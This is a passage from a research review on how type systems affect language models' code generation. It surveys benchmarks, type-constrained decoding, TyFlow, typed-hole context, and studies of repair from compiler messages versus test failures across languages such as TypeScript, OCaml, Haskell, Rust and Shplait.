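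JavaScript and TypeScript are the closest pair in the set. JavaScript scored higher in 19 of the 24 cases, usually by a point or two, and many of these gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. The largest gap favored TypeScript, with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scoring 28.8% in TypeScript and 6.3% in JavaScript. But a smaller version of the same model scored 22.6% in JavaScript, so the low figure probably reflects a problem with the output format. Overall, the results show no sign that writing types helped the models solve contest problems.

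### Compile failures and wrong answers in functional languages

A model may score low in a strict language because it cannot satisfy the compiler or because it cannot solve the problem. *Perish or Flourish?* (Lang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes for three functional languages, Haskell, OCaml and Scala, with Java as a baseline. The study gave three OpenAI models one attempt at each of 721 problems from LeetCode, a site for practising interview questions. All four languages are statically typed, so the study does not show how static languages compare with dynamic ones.

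GPT-5's results, in percent, were as follows. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Language | Passed | Did not compile | Failed tests | Timed out | Passed, of programs that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haskell | 42.3 | 24.3 | 32.6 | 0.8 | 55.9 |
| OCaml | 52.2 | 13.7 | 33.4 | 0.7 | 60.5 |
| Scala | 58.4 | 9.3 | 32.4 | 0 | 64.3 |
| Java | 61.1 | 4.6 | 27.5 | 6.8 | 64.1 |

Haskell is 19 points behind Java overall but only 8 points behind among programs that compiled, so more than half of the gap comes from code the compiler rejected. The true share may be somewhat different, because programs for hard problems probably fail to compile more often, and those that compiled would then be for easier problems on average. The compile failures include syntax errors, so the share of ill-typed Haskell programs, *t* in the earlier formula, is at most 24%.

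Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, compile failures in OCaml fell from 43% to 14%, test failures fell from 43% to 33%, and passes rose from 9% to 52%, so wrong answers did not simply replace compile failures. This does not test the shift hypothesis, because GPT-5 is better at solving problems as well as at writing OCaml. In Haskell, compile failures hardly changed, at 26% for GPT-3.5 and 24% for GPT-5, even though the pass rate tripled. Lang and colleagues suspect that the training data contains too little Haskell.

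Haskell's data is immutable too, so immutability, Valim's first reason, is not enough to make a language easy for models. Scala allows both functional and conventional code, and the models often wrote it as if it were Java. The most common style fault was using `return`, which Scala programmers avoid.

Scala's position also varied between tests, close to Java on the LeetCode problems but last in Multi-LCB. LeetCode supplies a template with the function's types, whereas Multi-LCB requires a complete program that reads its own input. The two tests also used different models, so the format may explain only part of the difference.

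Lang and colleagues switched off GPT-5's reasoning, which may have lowered its scores in the strict languages. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) reports that prompting models to reason in a structured way raised scores by 6.27% in static languages and 3.18% in dynamic ones. The paper attributes the larger gain to types giving the model constraints to reason with, though lower starting scores would also leave more room to improve. An agent could have fixed some of the compile failures, using extra tokens on the scale that Wu and colleagues measured.

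### Training data

According to Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues, The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training models, contains about 200 gigabytes of Python but only about 2 gigabytes of Julia. Ten of its 619 languages make up more than 90% of the code. Later training widens the gap because it depends on expert-written examples and on software that runs and checks a model's programs, and most of these are for a few popular languages.

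More training data can raise a model's score in a language without any change to the language's type checker. In *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs*, Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2023) had a model translate Python functions into five low-resource languages, kept the translations that passed tests, and trained models further on them. StarCoderBase-15B's score on MultiPL-E's OCaml problems rose from 6.9% to 19.9%.

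Two of the five languages, OCaml and Racket, make a useful pair. Both are functional languages with little public code, about 1 gigabyte of OCaml and half a gigabyte of Racket and its relative Scheme in the collection behind StarCoderBase. The additional training sets were also similar in size, with 43,401 functions in OCaml and 40,510 in Racket. OCaml is static and Racket dynamic. After the extra training, Racket was slightly ahead at every model size:

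| Model | OCaml | Racket |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-1B | 9.7% | 11.3% |
| StarCoderBase-15B | 19.9% | 21.0% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 27.4% | 29.1% |
| CodeLlama-70B | 29.3% | 33.1% |

The gaps are small, and they may exist partly because the problems were first written in Python. Showing the model the Python original made its translations into Racket much more successful but did not help with OCaml. This suggests that OCaml is less similar to Python than Racket is, which would put OCaml at a disadvantage on these problems.

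The same researchers also wrote 14 problems by hand, many of which gave the model definitions, such as a type for trees or shapes. On these problems, StarCoderBase-15B scored 50.6% in OCaml and 28.4% in Racket before any extra training. This could mean that types help as context when a problem has some structure. However, the model scored 48.7% in Lua, which is also dynamically typed, and 14 problems are too few to be conclusive. The extra training also reduced OCaml's lead over Racket to less than two percentage points.

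### Holding the training data constant

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, came closer to giving each language equal training. They trained 420 small models from scratch, each on one of seven languages, using the same range of model sizes and amounts of data for every language. The training code contained the same programs in different languages. They then estimated how much error in predicting the next token would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data. The error was lowest for C#, followed by Java and Rust, then Go, TypeScript, JavaScript and Python. All five static languages were therefore more predictable than the two dynamic ones, JavaScript and Python.

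Lower prediction error doesn't necessarily mean more correct code, though. Declarations and repeated type names are easy to predict, so they may lower the average error without making a program more likely to work. In the MultiPL-E study, Codex had the highest prediction error on JavaScript and TypeScript, yet it solved the most problems in those languages. The prediction figures probably came from an older version of Codex, which weakens the comparison.

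Yang and colleagues also trained models on all seven languages together and tested them on MultiPL-E. The models scored higher in TypeScript than in JavaScript in all eight comparisons, which covered four model sizes and two ways of arranging the training data. The average difference was 4 points. This is the best result for types in any of these benchmarks, but 4 points is only about six problems, and the TypeScript prompts contained types that the JavaScript prompts lacked. In Multi-LCB, where neither prompt had types, scores were usually higher in JavaScript. This result and the 2.5-point drop in Codex's score when its prompts contained only `any` suggest that much of TypeScript's advantage comes from information in the prompt. The arrangement of the training data could matter more than types or prompts, since placing each program next to its translation raised the largest model's score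 in Java from 14.6% to 32.3%.

A cleaner experiment would start with a large collection of TypeScript and make a copy with the types removed. Software can remove them automatically because they have almost no effect on how the programs run. The experimenter would train one model on each version and test both on the same input-output problems, at first without type checking. Because the programmers, libraries and variable names would be the same in both versions, a difference in scores would come from the annotations. The experimenter would then add types to the prompts to measure their value as context, and type-check the generated programs to count how many correct ones the checker rejects.

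The annotated copy would contain more tokens, so the experimenter could train the two models on equal numbers of programs or equal numbers of tokens, but not both, and would have to try each. The method also works only for gradual types, because removing the types from Haskell or Rust would not leave a working language. For those languages, the best available comparison is between a pair such as OCaml and Racket, with similar amounts of training data, on problems not originally written in Python.

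## Forcing a model to produce well-typed code

Type-constrained decoding blocks tokens that cannot lead to a well-typed program, so an experimenter can change the type checking and nothing else. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for TypeScript.

### How the decoder checks an unfinished program

An ordinary type checker can't do this job, because it reports an error for almost every unfinished program. If *L* is the set of well-typed programs, the decoder accepts the text *s* only if there is some further text *s′* such that *s* followed by *s′* is in *L*. It works like this:

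1. The decoder draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities.
2. The decoder adds the token to the program so far and checks whether the result can still become a well-typed program.
3. If it can, the token stays. If it can't, the decoder sets the token's probability to zero, rescales the others and draws again, without running the model a second time.
4. The decoder accepts the marker that ends the program only when the program is complete and well-typed.

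The method depends on the *prefix property*, which means that whatever the decoder has accepted so far is the beginning of at least one well-typed program. The decoder can therefore always accept some next token, and any program the model finishes will satisfy the type rules, but the property does not guarantee that the model will finish.

In one of the paper's examples, a model is writing a function that checks whether a piece of text is a whole number, and has got this far:

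```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The decoder has recorded that `num` is a number and that `parseInt` needs text as its first argument. It treats five possible continuations as follows:

| Continuation | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `;` | Reject | The bracket is still open |
| `ber` | Reject | The program has no variable called `number` |
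| `()` | Reject | `num` is not a function, so the program can't call it |
| `, 10)` | Reject | The first argument would be a number |
| `.toString()` | Accept | The first argument becomes text |

A decoder that checked only syntax would reject the semicolon but accept the other continuations. Without constraints, CodeLlama 34B chose `, 10)`, and the program did not compile. Type constraints led it to choose `.toString()` instead.

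The decoder accepts the full stop after `num` only if further code can turn the number into text. To check this, it searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations that turn a value of one type into a value of another. From `number`, the member `toString` leads to a function that returns text, and calling that function leads to `string`, the type that `parseInt` needs. Adding another number leads back to `number`, which the search skips because it has already visited that type.

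Some operations produce ever more complicated types, so the search could go on forever. Mündler and colleagues made it skip functions more complicated than both the current type and the required one, unless they lead to a basic type that the search has not yet reached. As a result, the decoder sometimes refuses a valid expression, but it still never lets the model start code that can't be completed with the required type.

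### Six models on short TypeScript functions

The experiment tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems. The models wrote functions from a description and a signature (synthesis), translated Python functions into TypeScript, and repaired programs that had failed to compile, using the compiler's message. In synthesis, each model made four attempts at each of 159 HumanEval problems and one at each of 384 MBPP problems.

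The decoder supports only part of TypeScript. It does not handle user-defined classes or types, most imported libraries, or functions used before they are declared. To estimate what a complete decoder would achieve, Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled when generated without constraints and had the model regenerate only the others with the decoder on.

In synthesis, the number of programs that failed to compile fell by an average of 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. (The counts for individual models give slightly different averages, 75.3% and 52.1%.) An ideal method that removed every syntax error and nothing else would have achieved 9.0% and 4.8%. Pass@1 rose much less. The last two columns here are averages over the six models:

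| Task | Average relative gain in pass@1 | HumanEval, before and after | MBPP, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | 3.5% | 57.4%, 59.3% | 60.0%, 61.9% |
| Translation | 5.0% | 75.0%, 77.9% | 73.0%, 76.5% |
| Repair | 37.0% | 34.1%, 41.0% | 29.0%, 37.2% |

Repair gained the most because it had the most compile failures to remove. After an unconstrained repair attempt, 33% of the HumanEval programs and 47% of the MBPP programs still did not compile, compared with 8% and 11% in synthesis.

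Constrained generation took 39.1% longer on HumanEval and 52.1% longer on MBPP, using an unoptimized decoder written in Python. The extra time is fairly modest because the decoder rarely rejects a token. With Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, the decoder accepted the first token sampled in 99.4% of cases. Checking the model's whole vocabulary before sampling each token, as earlier systems did, took more than five minutes on every problem.

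Some programs still failed to compile, mainly because the models never finished them. In one case, CodeLlama 34B tried to call `.sort` on a number. The decoder blocked the call, so the model wrote `.toString` and then kept adding well-typed operations that sliced, split and reversed the text without getting closer to finishing the program.

### What became of the programs that did not compile

The gain from removing type errors cannot exceed the share of programs that had them. For Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest of the six models, 17 of 636 HumanEval programs (2.7%) failed to compile. Its pass@1 rose by 2.2 points, from 79.6% to 81.8%, so 14 of the 17 became correct. On MBPP, 19 of 384 programs (4.9%) failed to compile, but pass@1 rose only from 76.3% to 76.6%, a gain of one program. The chance that a repaired program is correct, *r*, was therefore about 82% on HumanEval and 5% on MBPP.

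The same calculation is possible for every model, since the programs that had compiled did not change:

| Model | HumanEval: failed to compile | Compiled after rewriting | Also passed tests | MBPP: failed to compile | Compiled after rewriting | Also passed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 | 59 | 7 | 67 | 40 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45 | 32 | 11 | 30 | 20 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | 13 | 11 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
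| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 26 | 21 | 14 | 32 | 13 | 7 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86 | 58 | 15 | 80 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 | 15 | 14 | 19 | 6 | 1 |
| All | 292 | 198 | 72 | 248 | 131 | 43 |

Of the 540 programs that had failed to compile, 211 still did not compile, 214 compiled but failed their tests, and 115, about one in five, passed. The shift hypothesis, that nearly all type errors would turn into test failures, is therefore too pessimistic. But about two in three of the programs that compiled after rewriting were still wrong. Stronger models generally did better. On HumanEval, Gemma 2 27B fixed 11 of its 15 failures, while Gemma 2 2B fixed only 7 of 103.

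The constraints may not account for all of the improvement. A model that samples at random would also solve some of these problems on a second attempt without constraints, and the experiment did not include such an attempt for comparison. Qwen's 17 failures on HumanEval may also come from only a few problems, because the model tried each one four times.

### Where the 94% figure comes from

GitHub's 94% figure comes from this experiment and describes compilation errors in TypeScript written by six fairly small models. On average, 6% were syntax errors, and Mündler and colleagues attribute the other 94% to failed type checks.

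Most of the wrong programs compiled. In synthesis, type errors accounted for about 16% of all failed programs on HumanEval and 25% on MBPP. Rewriting the programs under constraints removed less than 5% of all failures on either benchmark. *TyFlow* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites another estimate, in which type errors made up 33.6% of all failures.

Some of the type errors would also have been harmless. Gemma 2 9B wrote a function that starts with an empty list and adds elements to it. TypeScript inferred that the list could never contain anything and rejected the line that added the first element, but the program would have run correctly as JavaScript. The call `parseInt(num, 10)` would usually have worked too, because JavaScript converts the number to text. Other errors pointed to real bugs. Gemma 2 2B called `split()` without an argument, which divides a sentence into words in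 Python but leaves it in one piece in JavaScript.

The experiment did not include an untyped language, so it cannot show that typed languages lead to more correct programs. Showing that would require comparing pass rates on the same problems across typed and untyped languages, as Multi-LCB does.

### When the decoder constrains every program

Mündler and colleagues used constraints only where free generation had failed. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same decoder and the same six models with the constraints on for every program. They ran each model ten times on HumanEval at each of three temperatures (the temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens). At the temperature Mündler and colleagues had used, the results in percent were:

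| Model | Passed tests, constrained | Passed tests, free | Compiled, constrained | Compiled, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26.6 | 28.5 | 87.6 | 83.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.0 | 59.2 | 93.1 | 94.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 68.4 | 70.4 | 96.7 | 97.6 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 61.8 | 71.2 | 91.3 | 96.0 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 39.4 | 40.8 | 92.0 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 74.7 | 81.5 | 94.2 | 97.2 |

Every model passed more tests without the constraints, though the differences for Gemma 2 2B and CodeLlama 34B were not statistically significant at this temperature. With the constraints, those two models produced more code that compiled, while the other four produced less.

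Biagiola and colleagues blame the parts of TypeScript that the decoder does not support. For example, a model may try to call a helper function and define it further down, which TypeScript allows, but the decoder rejects the name because the program has not declared it yet. The model then has to continue with code to which it assigns a low probability, and often rambles until it reaches the limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds. Unconstrained generation almost never reached either limit. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes the same problem with a typed version of Lua, where the constraints sometimes led to poor programs or programs that never ended.

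Two more experiments support this explanation. Training the models on code that the decoder accepts reduced the number of programs that ran out of time by 53% to 73%, and those that ran out of tokens by 74% to 94%. Biagiola and colleagues also tested a decoder that checks only syntax but covers the whole language. It raised the share of correct programs by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. When they made this decoder incomplete, correctness fell by as much as 97%.

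The two studies of type constraints are compatible because Mündler and colleagues estimated what a complete decoder might achieve, while Biagiola and colleagues measured what the existing one does. A programmer could also use the procedure behind the estimate, by letting the model write freely, compiling the result, and turning on the constraints only if compilation fails. The fair comparison is then with giving the model the error message and letting it try again, which needs no special decoder.

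### Building a program from its typing proof

Huang and colleagues object instead that constrained decoding excludes ill-typed programs but does not help the model choose among well-typed ones. In their example, a model had to write a Java function that returns the first odd number in a list. Without type constraints, the model wrote a function that returned a variable that did not exist. With them, it avoided that error but wrote a different program that was well-typed and still wrong.

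Their system, TyFlow, has the model choose typing rules instead of writing text. Each rule says how to build a larger well-typed program from smaller ones, so a complete series of choices produces both a program and a proof that it is well-typed. To build `((x: boolean) => x)(true)`, which passes `true` to a function that returns its input, the model would proceed as follows:

1. The goal is a program of any type. The model chooses the rule for function calls, which creates two smaller goals: a function that accepts some type *A*, and an argument of type *A*.
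2. For the function, the model chooses the rule for function definitions. The new goal is the function's body, which may use the parameter.
3. For the body, the model chooses the rule for variables, names the parameter `x` and gives it the type boolean. This settles *A* in the other goal too.
4. The remaining goal is an argument of type boolean, and the model chooses `true`.

At each step, the model receives the current goal and the variables it may use, with their types, so it doesn't have to find this information in the earlier code.

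Huang and colleagues trained two small models to work this way in part of Java and in SuFu, a research language with very little public code. They compared them with the same models trained to write ordinary text:

| Language | Model size | Failed to compile, text | Failed to compile, TyFlow | Pass@1, text | Pass@1, TyFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuFu | 220 million | 83% | 0% | 24% | 38% |
| SuFu | 2 billion | 61% | 0% | 29% | 43% |
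| Java | 220 million | 39% | 4% | 10% | 12% |
| Java | 2 billion | 15% | 3% | 18% | 23% |

The SuFu test had only 58 problems, so the gain was eight problems for each model. In Java, the smaller model's gain was about one problem.

Huang and colleagues conclude that TyFlow gives models a deeper understanding of types, but their breakdown of the SuFu results suggests that most of the improvement came from the checks. With all checks off, the smaller model scored 24%, the same as the model that wrote text, and 74% of its programs did not compile. Its score rose to 38% when the system rejected steps that broke the type rules. Discarding the text model's programs that did not compile raised that model's score to 31%. The new representation may therefore add something when combined with checks, but the evidence is a difference of four problems.

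TyFlow also needs a formal description of the language's typing rules and a model trained to use them. The Java version leaves out advanced features such as lambda expressions (short functions without a name), so it is still far from handling most real projects.

### Types as context

A model can also use types as information, with no restriction on what it writes. Blinn, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this on small web applications in *Statically Contextualizing Large Language Models with Typed Holes*. A typed hole is a gap in a program for which the language's tools can work out the required type. In their experiment, the gap was the body of a function called `update`, which takes the application's state and a user's action and returns the new state.

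The types of that function are called `Model` and `Action`, and their definitions are usually in another file. Without the definitions for one application, which lets the user paint with emoji, GPT-4 invented plausible actions such as "Paint" and "Undo". The real actions included "StampEmoji" and "FillRow". Blinn and colleagues therefore added the definition of every type in the function's signature to the prompt, then the definitions of any types mentioned in those, and so on until only basic types such as text remained. They also added the headers (names and types) of up to ten existing functions that could help produce the required type.

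They wrote five applications for the purpose, so that no model could have seen them in training, and had GPT-4 fill each gap 20 times in each setting. Hazel is a research language similar to OCaml. The figures are the average percentage of tests passed, first without and then with up to two rounds in which GPT-4 could correct errors reported by the language's tools:

| Added to the prompt | Hazel | Hazel, with corrections | TypeScript | TypeScript, with corrections |
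|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Function headers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Type definitions | 12 | 34 | 53 | 63 |
| Type definitions and function headers | 48 | 76 | 73 | 80 |
| Code that resembles the prompt | 10 | 18 | 15 | 23 |
| All the application's code | 54 | 79 | 70 | 76 |

These effects are far larger than the small drop in Codex's performance when `any` replaced the types in its prompts. Codex was solving self-contained problems whose descriptions already covered most of what the types would have added. In the web applications, the definitions contained information that GPT-4 needed and could not infer. Error messages alone did not help in either language, but they helped considerably once GPT-4 had the definitions.

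The experiment provides less evidence about whether the program needs types. GPT-4 did about as well when given all the application's code, which was easy to supply because the applications averaged only about 1,370 characters, compared with 890 for the selected types and headers. The types were mainly useful for finding the right definitions. A search for similar-looking code often returned part of a to-do application instead, because it contained the words "Model" and "Action", and GPT-4 then sometimes tried to write a to-do application. Blinn and colleagues did not test an untyped version, where the same facts might be in comments or in the code that handles each action.

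Including function headers in the prompt did not always help. StarCoder2, a much smaller open model, did worse with them on two of the five applications because it tended to use functions that had a suitable type but were irrelevant to the task.

### Stronger models and stricter languages

In short TypeScript functions, models make few compile errors for constraints to fix. Even with Qwen2.5 32B, an open model from 2024, only 2.7% of HumanEval solutions failed to compile. Failure rates were higher in stricter or less common languages. Mündler and colleagues cite a benchmark of difficult Rust problems in which 18% of the programs by OpenAI's o1-mini and 27% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not compile. In OCaml and Haskell, the rates were 40% to 60% for all the models tested. GPT-5 later did better in Lang and colleagues' tests, but still had trouble with Haskell.

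Type-constrained decoding is hard to use in these cases. It needs the model's full list of token probabilities, which commercial services do not provide, so only the companies that run the strongest models could add it. Several of them already use a simpler constraint on output to guarantee that structured data has the right format. Each language also needs its own decoder, and the part of a compiler that checks code can be very large. The compiler code for Rust is more than 600,000 lines long, according to *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026).

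Rust also exposes a weakness in the method, which cannot change code the model has already written. In an example from *Generative Compilation*, a model borrows the first part of a message under the name `tag`, deletes that part from the message, and then starts to use `tag`. Rust does not allow the deletion while the program still needs the borrowed text. The error becomes unavoidable only when the model writes the full stop in `tag.starts_with`, so the decoder would refuse that token. The sensible correction is to copy the text two lines earlier, but the decoder can only force the model to continue with something odd, such as a longer name that begins with "tag" and is not yet defined.

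Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues therefore replaced the refusal with an error message. While the model is still writing, their software fills the missing parts of the program with placeholders and runs the normal Rust compiler on it. If the compiler finds an error, the model receives the message and can change the earlier lines. The method works with closed models because it needs only the text they produce.

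Giving models compiler feedback before they finish a program was tested on seven models, including some leading commercial ones, in two demanding tasks: translating C code into Rust within whole projects, and using libraries whose interfaces had recently changed. In most combinations of model and task, fewer programs failed to compile and more were correct than when the model received the compiler's messages only at the end. So in mid-2026, strong models still made enough compilation errors in difficult Rust code for earlier feedback to help.

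## How models repair code from type errors and from test failures

A model can use type-checker messages or test output to decide how to fix a program. Most experiments cannot show which helps more, because their type errors and wrong answers occur in different programs. *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents* (Krishnamurthi and Flatt, 2026) compared the two kinds of feedback on the same mistakes.

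### Sixty planted errors in Shplait

Krishnamurthi and Flatt ran the comparison in Shplait, a teaching language similar to OCaml that keeps its run-time checks when the type checker is off. It can therefore run ill-typed programs safely, so a mistake could appear either as a type error or as failing tests. Most typed languages omit many run-time checks because the type checker has already ruled out the errors, so an ill-typed program might crash or compute nonsense. Gradually typed languages can run unchecked code, but their escape hatches, such as `Any`, make the comparison less clear. Very little Shplait code is public, so the researchers gave the models the language's documentation.

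Shplait infers types from how the code uses its values and reports an error when two uses conflict. The line it reports may be far from the mistake. It reported the line with the mistake in 39 of the 60 faulty programs, and a line between 1 and 44 lines away in the other 21.

Krishnamurthi and Flatt made the faulty programs from ten correct ones of 54 to 113 lines, such as a search tree, a parser and Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. They made six versions of each, with one type error per version, and every error had to make at least five tests fail. In an earlier version of the study, some errors were in code that no test ran, so an agent could "repair" them with any value of the right type, such as 42.

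An agent built on aider, an open-source coding tool, tried to repair programs with four levels of feedback. At the lowest level, the type checker was off and the agent received only test failures. At the other three, it received a type error message, which was longer at each level, and received test results only once the program passed the type check. The agent used Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, a small open model, and attempted each of 60 errors ten times at each level, for a total of 2,400 trials.

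### One mistake, reported in two ways

The search tree program has a function, `avl_inorder`, that lists the tree's keys in order. The correct version uses `append` to join the list from the left branch to the rest. One faulty version uses `cons`, which puts a single item at the front of a list:

```
cons(avl_inorder(l), cons(k, avl_inorder(r)))
```

The whole left-hand list therefore becomes one item in the new list. The medium-length type message gives the conflict and the place where the checker found it:

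```
typecheck failed: Int vs. Listof(Int)
sources: cons
location: code.rhm:87:6
```

With the type checker off, 8 of the 70 tests fail. The first failure looks like this:

```
got: [[], 5]
expected: [5]
```

The type message points to a cause, the call to `cons` that mixes an integer with a list of integers. The failing test shows only an unexpected empty list, so the model has to work out which of the program's 12 functions produced it. Krishnamurthi and Flatt suggest that type messages helped by improving the model's first guess. Successful repairs usually took a single round at every level of feedback, so the benefit did not come from guiding the model through several attempts.

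The longest message also listed the other expressions involved in the conflict. With that message, Qwen repaired this mistake in only two of ten runs, compared with eight from the tests alone and all ten with either of the shorter type error messages.

### More detail usually helped

Krishnamurthi and Flatt repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger commercial model, first with the original programs and then with every name replaced by a meaningless two-letter one. The figures are the percentage of trials in which the agent repaired the program:

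| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5, names obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing tests only | 33.5 | 92.8 | 62.8 |
| The two conflicting types | 41.7 | 93.3 | 54.0 |
| Types and the place of the conflict | 47.8 | 94.2 | 65.8 |
| Types and all the expressions involved | 52.8 | 95.7 | 69.7 |

The second level was meant to leave out locations, but a bug sometimes added one.

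The trend was highly statistically significant for Qwen, but the test treated ten runs of the same error as separate cases, and the errors came from only ten programs. The longest type message led to more repairs than the tests alone in nine of the ten programs. The shortest did so in only five, and about half of its overall advantage came from one program, which does arithmetic on polynomials. The evidence for detailed type messages is therefore much stronger than the evidence for type messages in general.

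The setup may also have put the tests at a disadvantage. At every level, the prompt said that the program contained a type error and explained how to interpret the checker's message, even when the agent would never see such a message. With tests alone, Qwen failed to make a usable edit or stopped editing early in 23% of trials, compared with 4% to 8% at the other levels. A prompt written for test failures might have lowered that rate.

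Haiku repaired nearly everything when the names were meaningful, so type messages could add little. It often recognised these well-known algorithms even with the names obscured, and in one case identified Dijkstra's algorithm from the structure of the code. Obscuring the names still cut its success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points, and the shortest type message then did worse than the tests. This is probably because expected and actual outputs show what a program is for, while a type message such as "Int vs. Listof(Int)" does not. No agent received both a type message and failing tests, though a programmer using Python or TypeScript could easily supply both.

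Haiku read fewer tokens per trial with type messages (8,600 to 8,800) than with tests alone (about 14,700), because the agent received the full log when tests failed. A shorter log might have worked just as well, but Krishnamurthi and Flatt did not try one.

### Why 97.9% of the type-correct repairs passed their tests

Of the 1,800 Qwen trials with type messages, 872 ended with a program that passed the type check, and 854 of those programs (97.9%) also passed all the tests. This seems to support the popular belief among users of typed languages that a program which type-checks probably works.

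But Krishnamurthi and Flatt warn that the high figure may result from their study design. Each faulty program was a correct program with one change, so undoing that change fixed it. The prompt also asked for the smallest edit. And the figure is based on the final programs, so an agent whose first type-correct repair failed the tests could still have corrected it in a later round.

The count may also leave out some failures. Its 18 failures equal the number of trials that ran out of time with a program that passed the type check but failed tests. Another 780 trials ended when the agent reached aider's retry limit, and the published results do not show how many of these ended in type errors and how many in test failures. The 97.9% is right only if none of those 780 programs had passed the type check.

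Programs that models write themselves can have faults besides the type error. In Mündler and colleagues' experiment, only about a third of the programs that compiled after rewriting passed their tests.

### Errors in programs that models wrote

In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to sort 86,726 compile and run-time errors by cause. The errors came from solutions to programming-contest problems, written in C, C++, Java and Rust by seven models, most of them small or from early 2025. GPT-4.1-mini's labels exactly matched those of human experts for 81% to 91% of a sample, depending on the language and the kind of error.

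Rust had the most errors of both kinds. The last two columns cover only the run-time errors that occurred with the plain prompt, and the final one is calculated from the published categories:

| Language | Compile errors | Run-time errors | Run-time errors, plain prompt | The same, without overflow and input errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 9,953 | 5,605 | 1,616 | 1,485 |
| Java | 6,996 | 8,279 | 4,051 | 2,786 |
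| C | 12,304 | 9,135 | 2,955 | 2,774 |
| Rust | 23,416 | 11,038 | 5,700 | 1,928 |

Some of this difference comes from what each language reports as an error. The result therefore supports the shift hypothesis less than it first appears to, even though Rust's strict compiler did not leave fewer errors for later. In 44% of Rust's run-time errors with the plain prompt, a number grew too large for its type. Rust's debug mode then stops the program, whereas C, C++ and Java normally continue with a wrong number. Java and Rust are also stricter about badly formatted input, which C and C++ programs often misread without any error. Without these two categories, Rust has fewer run-time errors than Java or C. The same faults in C would mostly count as wrong answers, which the study left out.

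*PROBE* (2026), by the same three researchers, describes the benchmark behind most of these programs and includes the wrong answers, as well as results for Python. Qwen2.5 14B's programs passed 38% of the tests in Python and 24% in Rust, where 42% of the tests failed because the program did not compile. Its Rust programs that did compile passed 41%. For all six models in the benchmark, the share of tests passed by compiled Rust programs was within four points of the share passed by Python programs, so the programs the compiler accepted did not pass many more tests than the Python ones.

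### What happened after feedback

A model whose program failed could try again up to twice. If the program had not compiled, the model received the compiler's message. Nogueira and colleagues then recorded what became of each error:

| Compile error | Still there | Gone, but the program still failed | Program passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type mismatch | 33.7% | 58.5% | 7.8% |
| Rust ownership or lifetime error | 33.6% | 53.5% | 12.9% |
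| Unmet type requirement, mostly in Rust | 18.1% | 69.0% | 13.0% |
| Missing import | 19.6% | 68.0% | 12.4% |
| Undeclared variable | 23.6% | 71.0% | 5.3% |

Even when a type mismatch disappeared, only about 12% of the programs passed their tests, compared with 97.9% for the planted errors in Shplait.

The 58.5% is an upper limit on the share of programs that compiled but gave wrong results, because it can include programs with a different compile error. There were probably many of these. In *PROBE*, feedback eliminated fewer than half of the compile failures in each of the four compiled languages, but about two thirds or more of each kind of error in the table. Many programs must therefore have had several compile errors or gained a new one during the repair.

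The row for missing imports suggests that the type errors were not the main problem. Adding an import is easy and has nothing to do with whether the algorithm is right, yet only 12.4% of those programs ended up passing, so most must have had other faults. The models also had little help in finding wrong answers, because when a program compiled but failed its tests, the feedback reported only the failure and not the input, the output or the expected result.

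Nogueira and colleagues also report how feedback changed the share of tests with each outcome, averaged over the six models and given here in percentage points:

| Language | Compile failures | Wrong answers | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | −8 | +3 | +7 |
| C++ | −5 | 0 | +6 |
| C | −4 | 0 | +6 |
| Java | −1 | 0 | +4 |
| Python | 0 | +1 | +4 |

Wrong answers in Rust rose by only three points, and crashes and timeouts fell slightly, so some of the repaired programs must have passed at least some tests. But compiler messages cannot explain all of Rust's seven-point gain in passes. Python gained four points with almost no compile errors to fix, because the models could try again after a crash, a timeout or a wrong answer. If Rust gained about as much from such retries, compiler messages account for about three of its seven points. Counting only programs that passed every test, Rust gained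 six points and Python four, which leaves about two for compiler messages. The shift hypothesis is therefore too pessimistic here as well, but most of the programs whose compile errors disappeared did not become correct.

### Informative messages without a type checker

Models writing Python can also receive precise error messages, but only after the program has run. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) tested seven models on HumanEval and gave each one up to four chances to repair its code from the error message. The models repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that gave a wrong answer. A static checker would report most undefined names before the program runs, but the models did well here without one because Python's own message includes the missing name.

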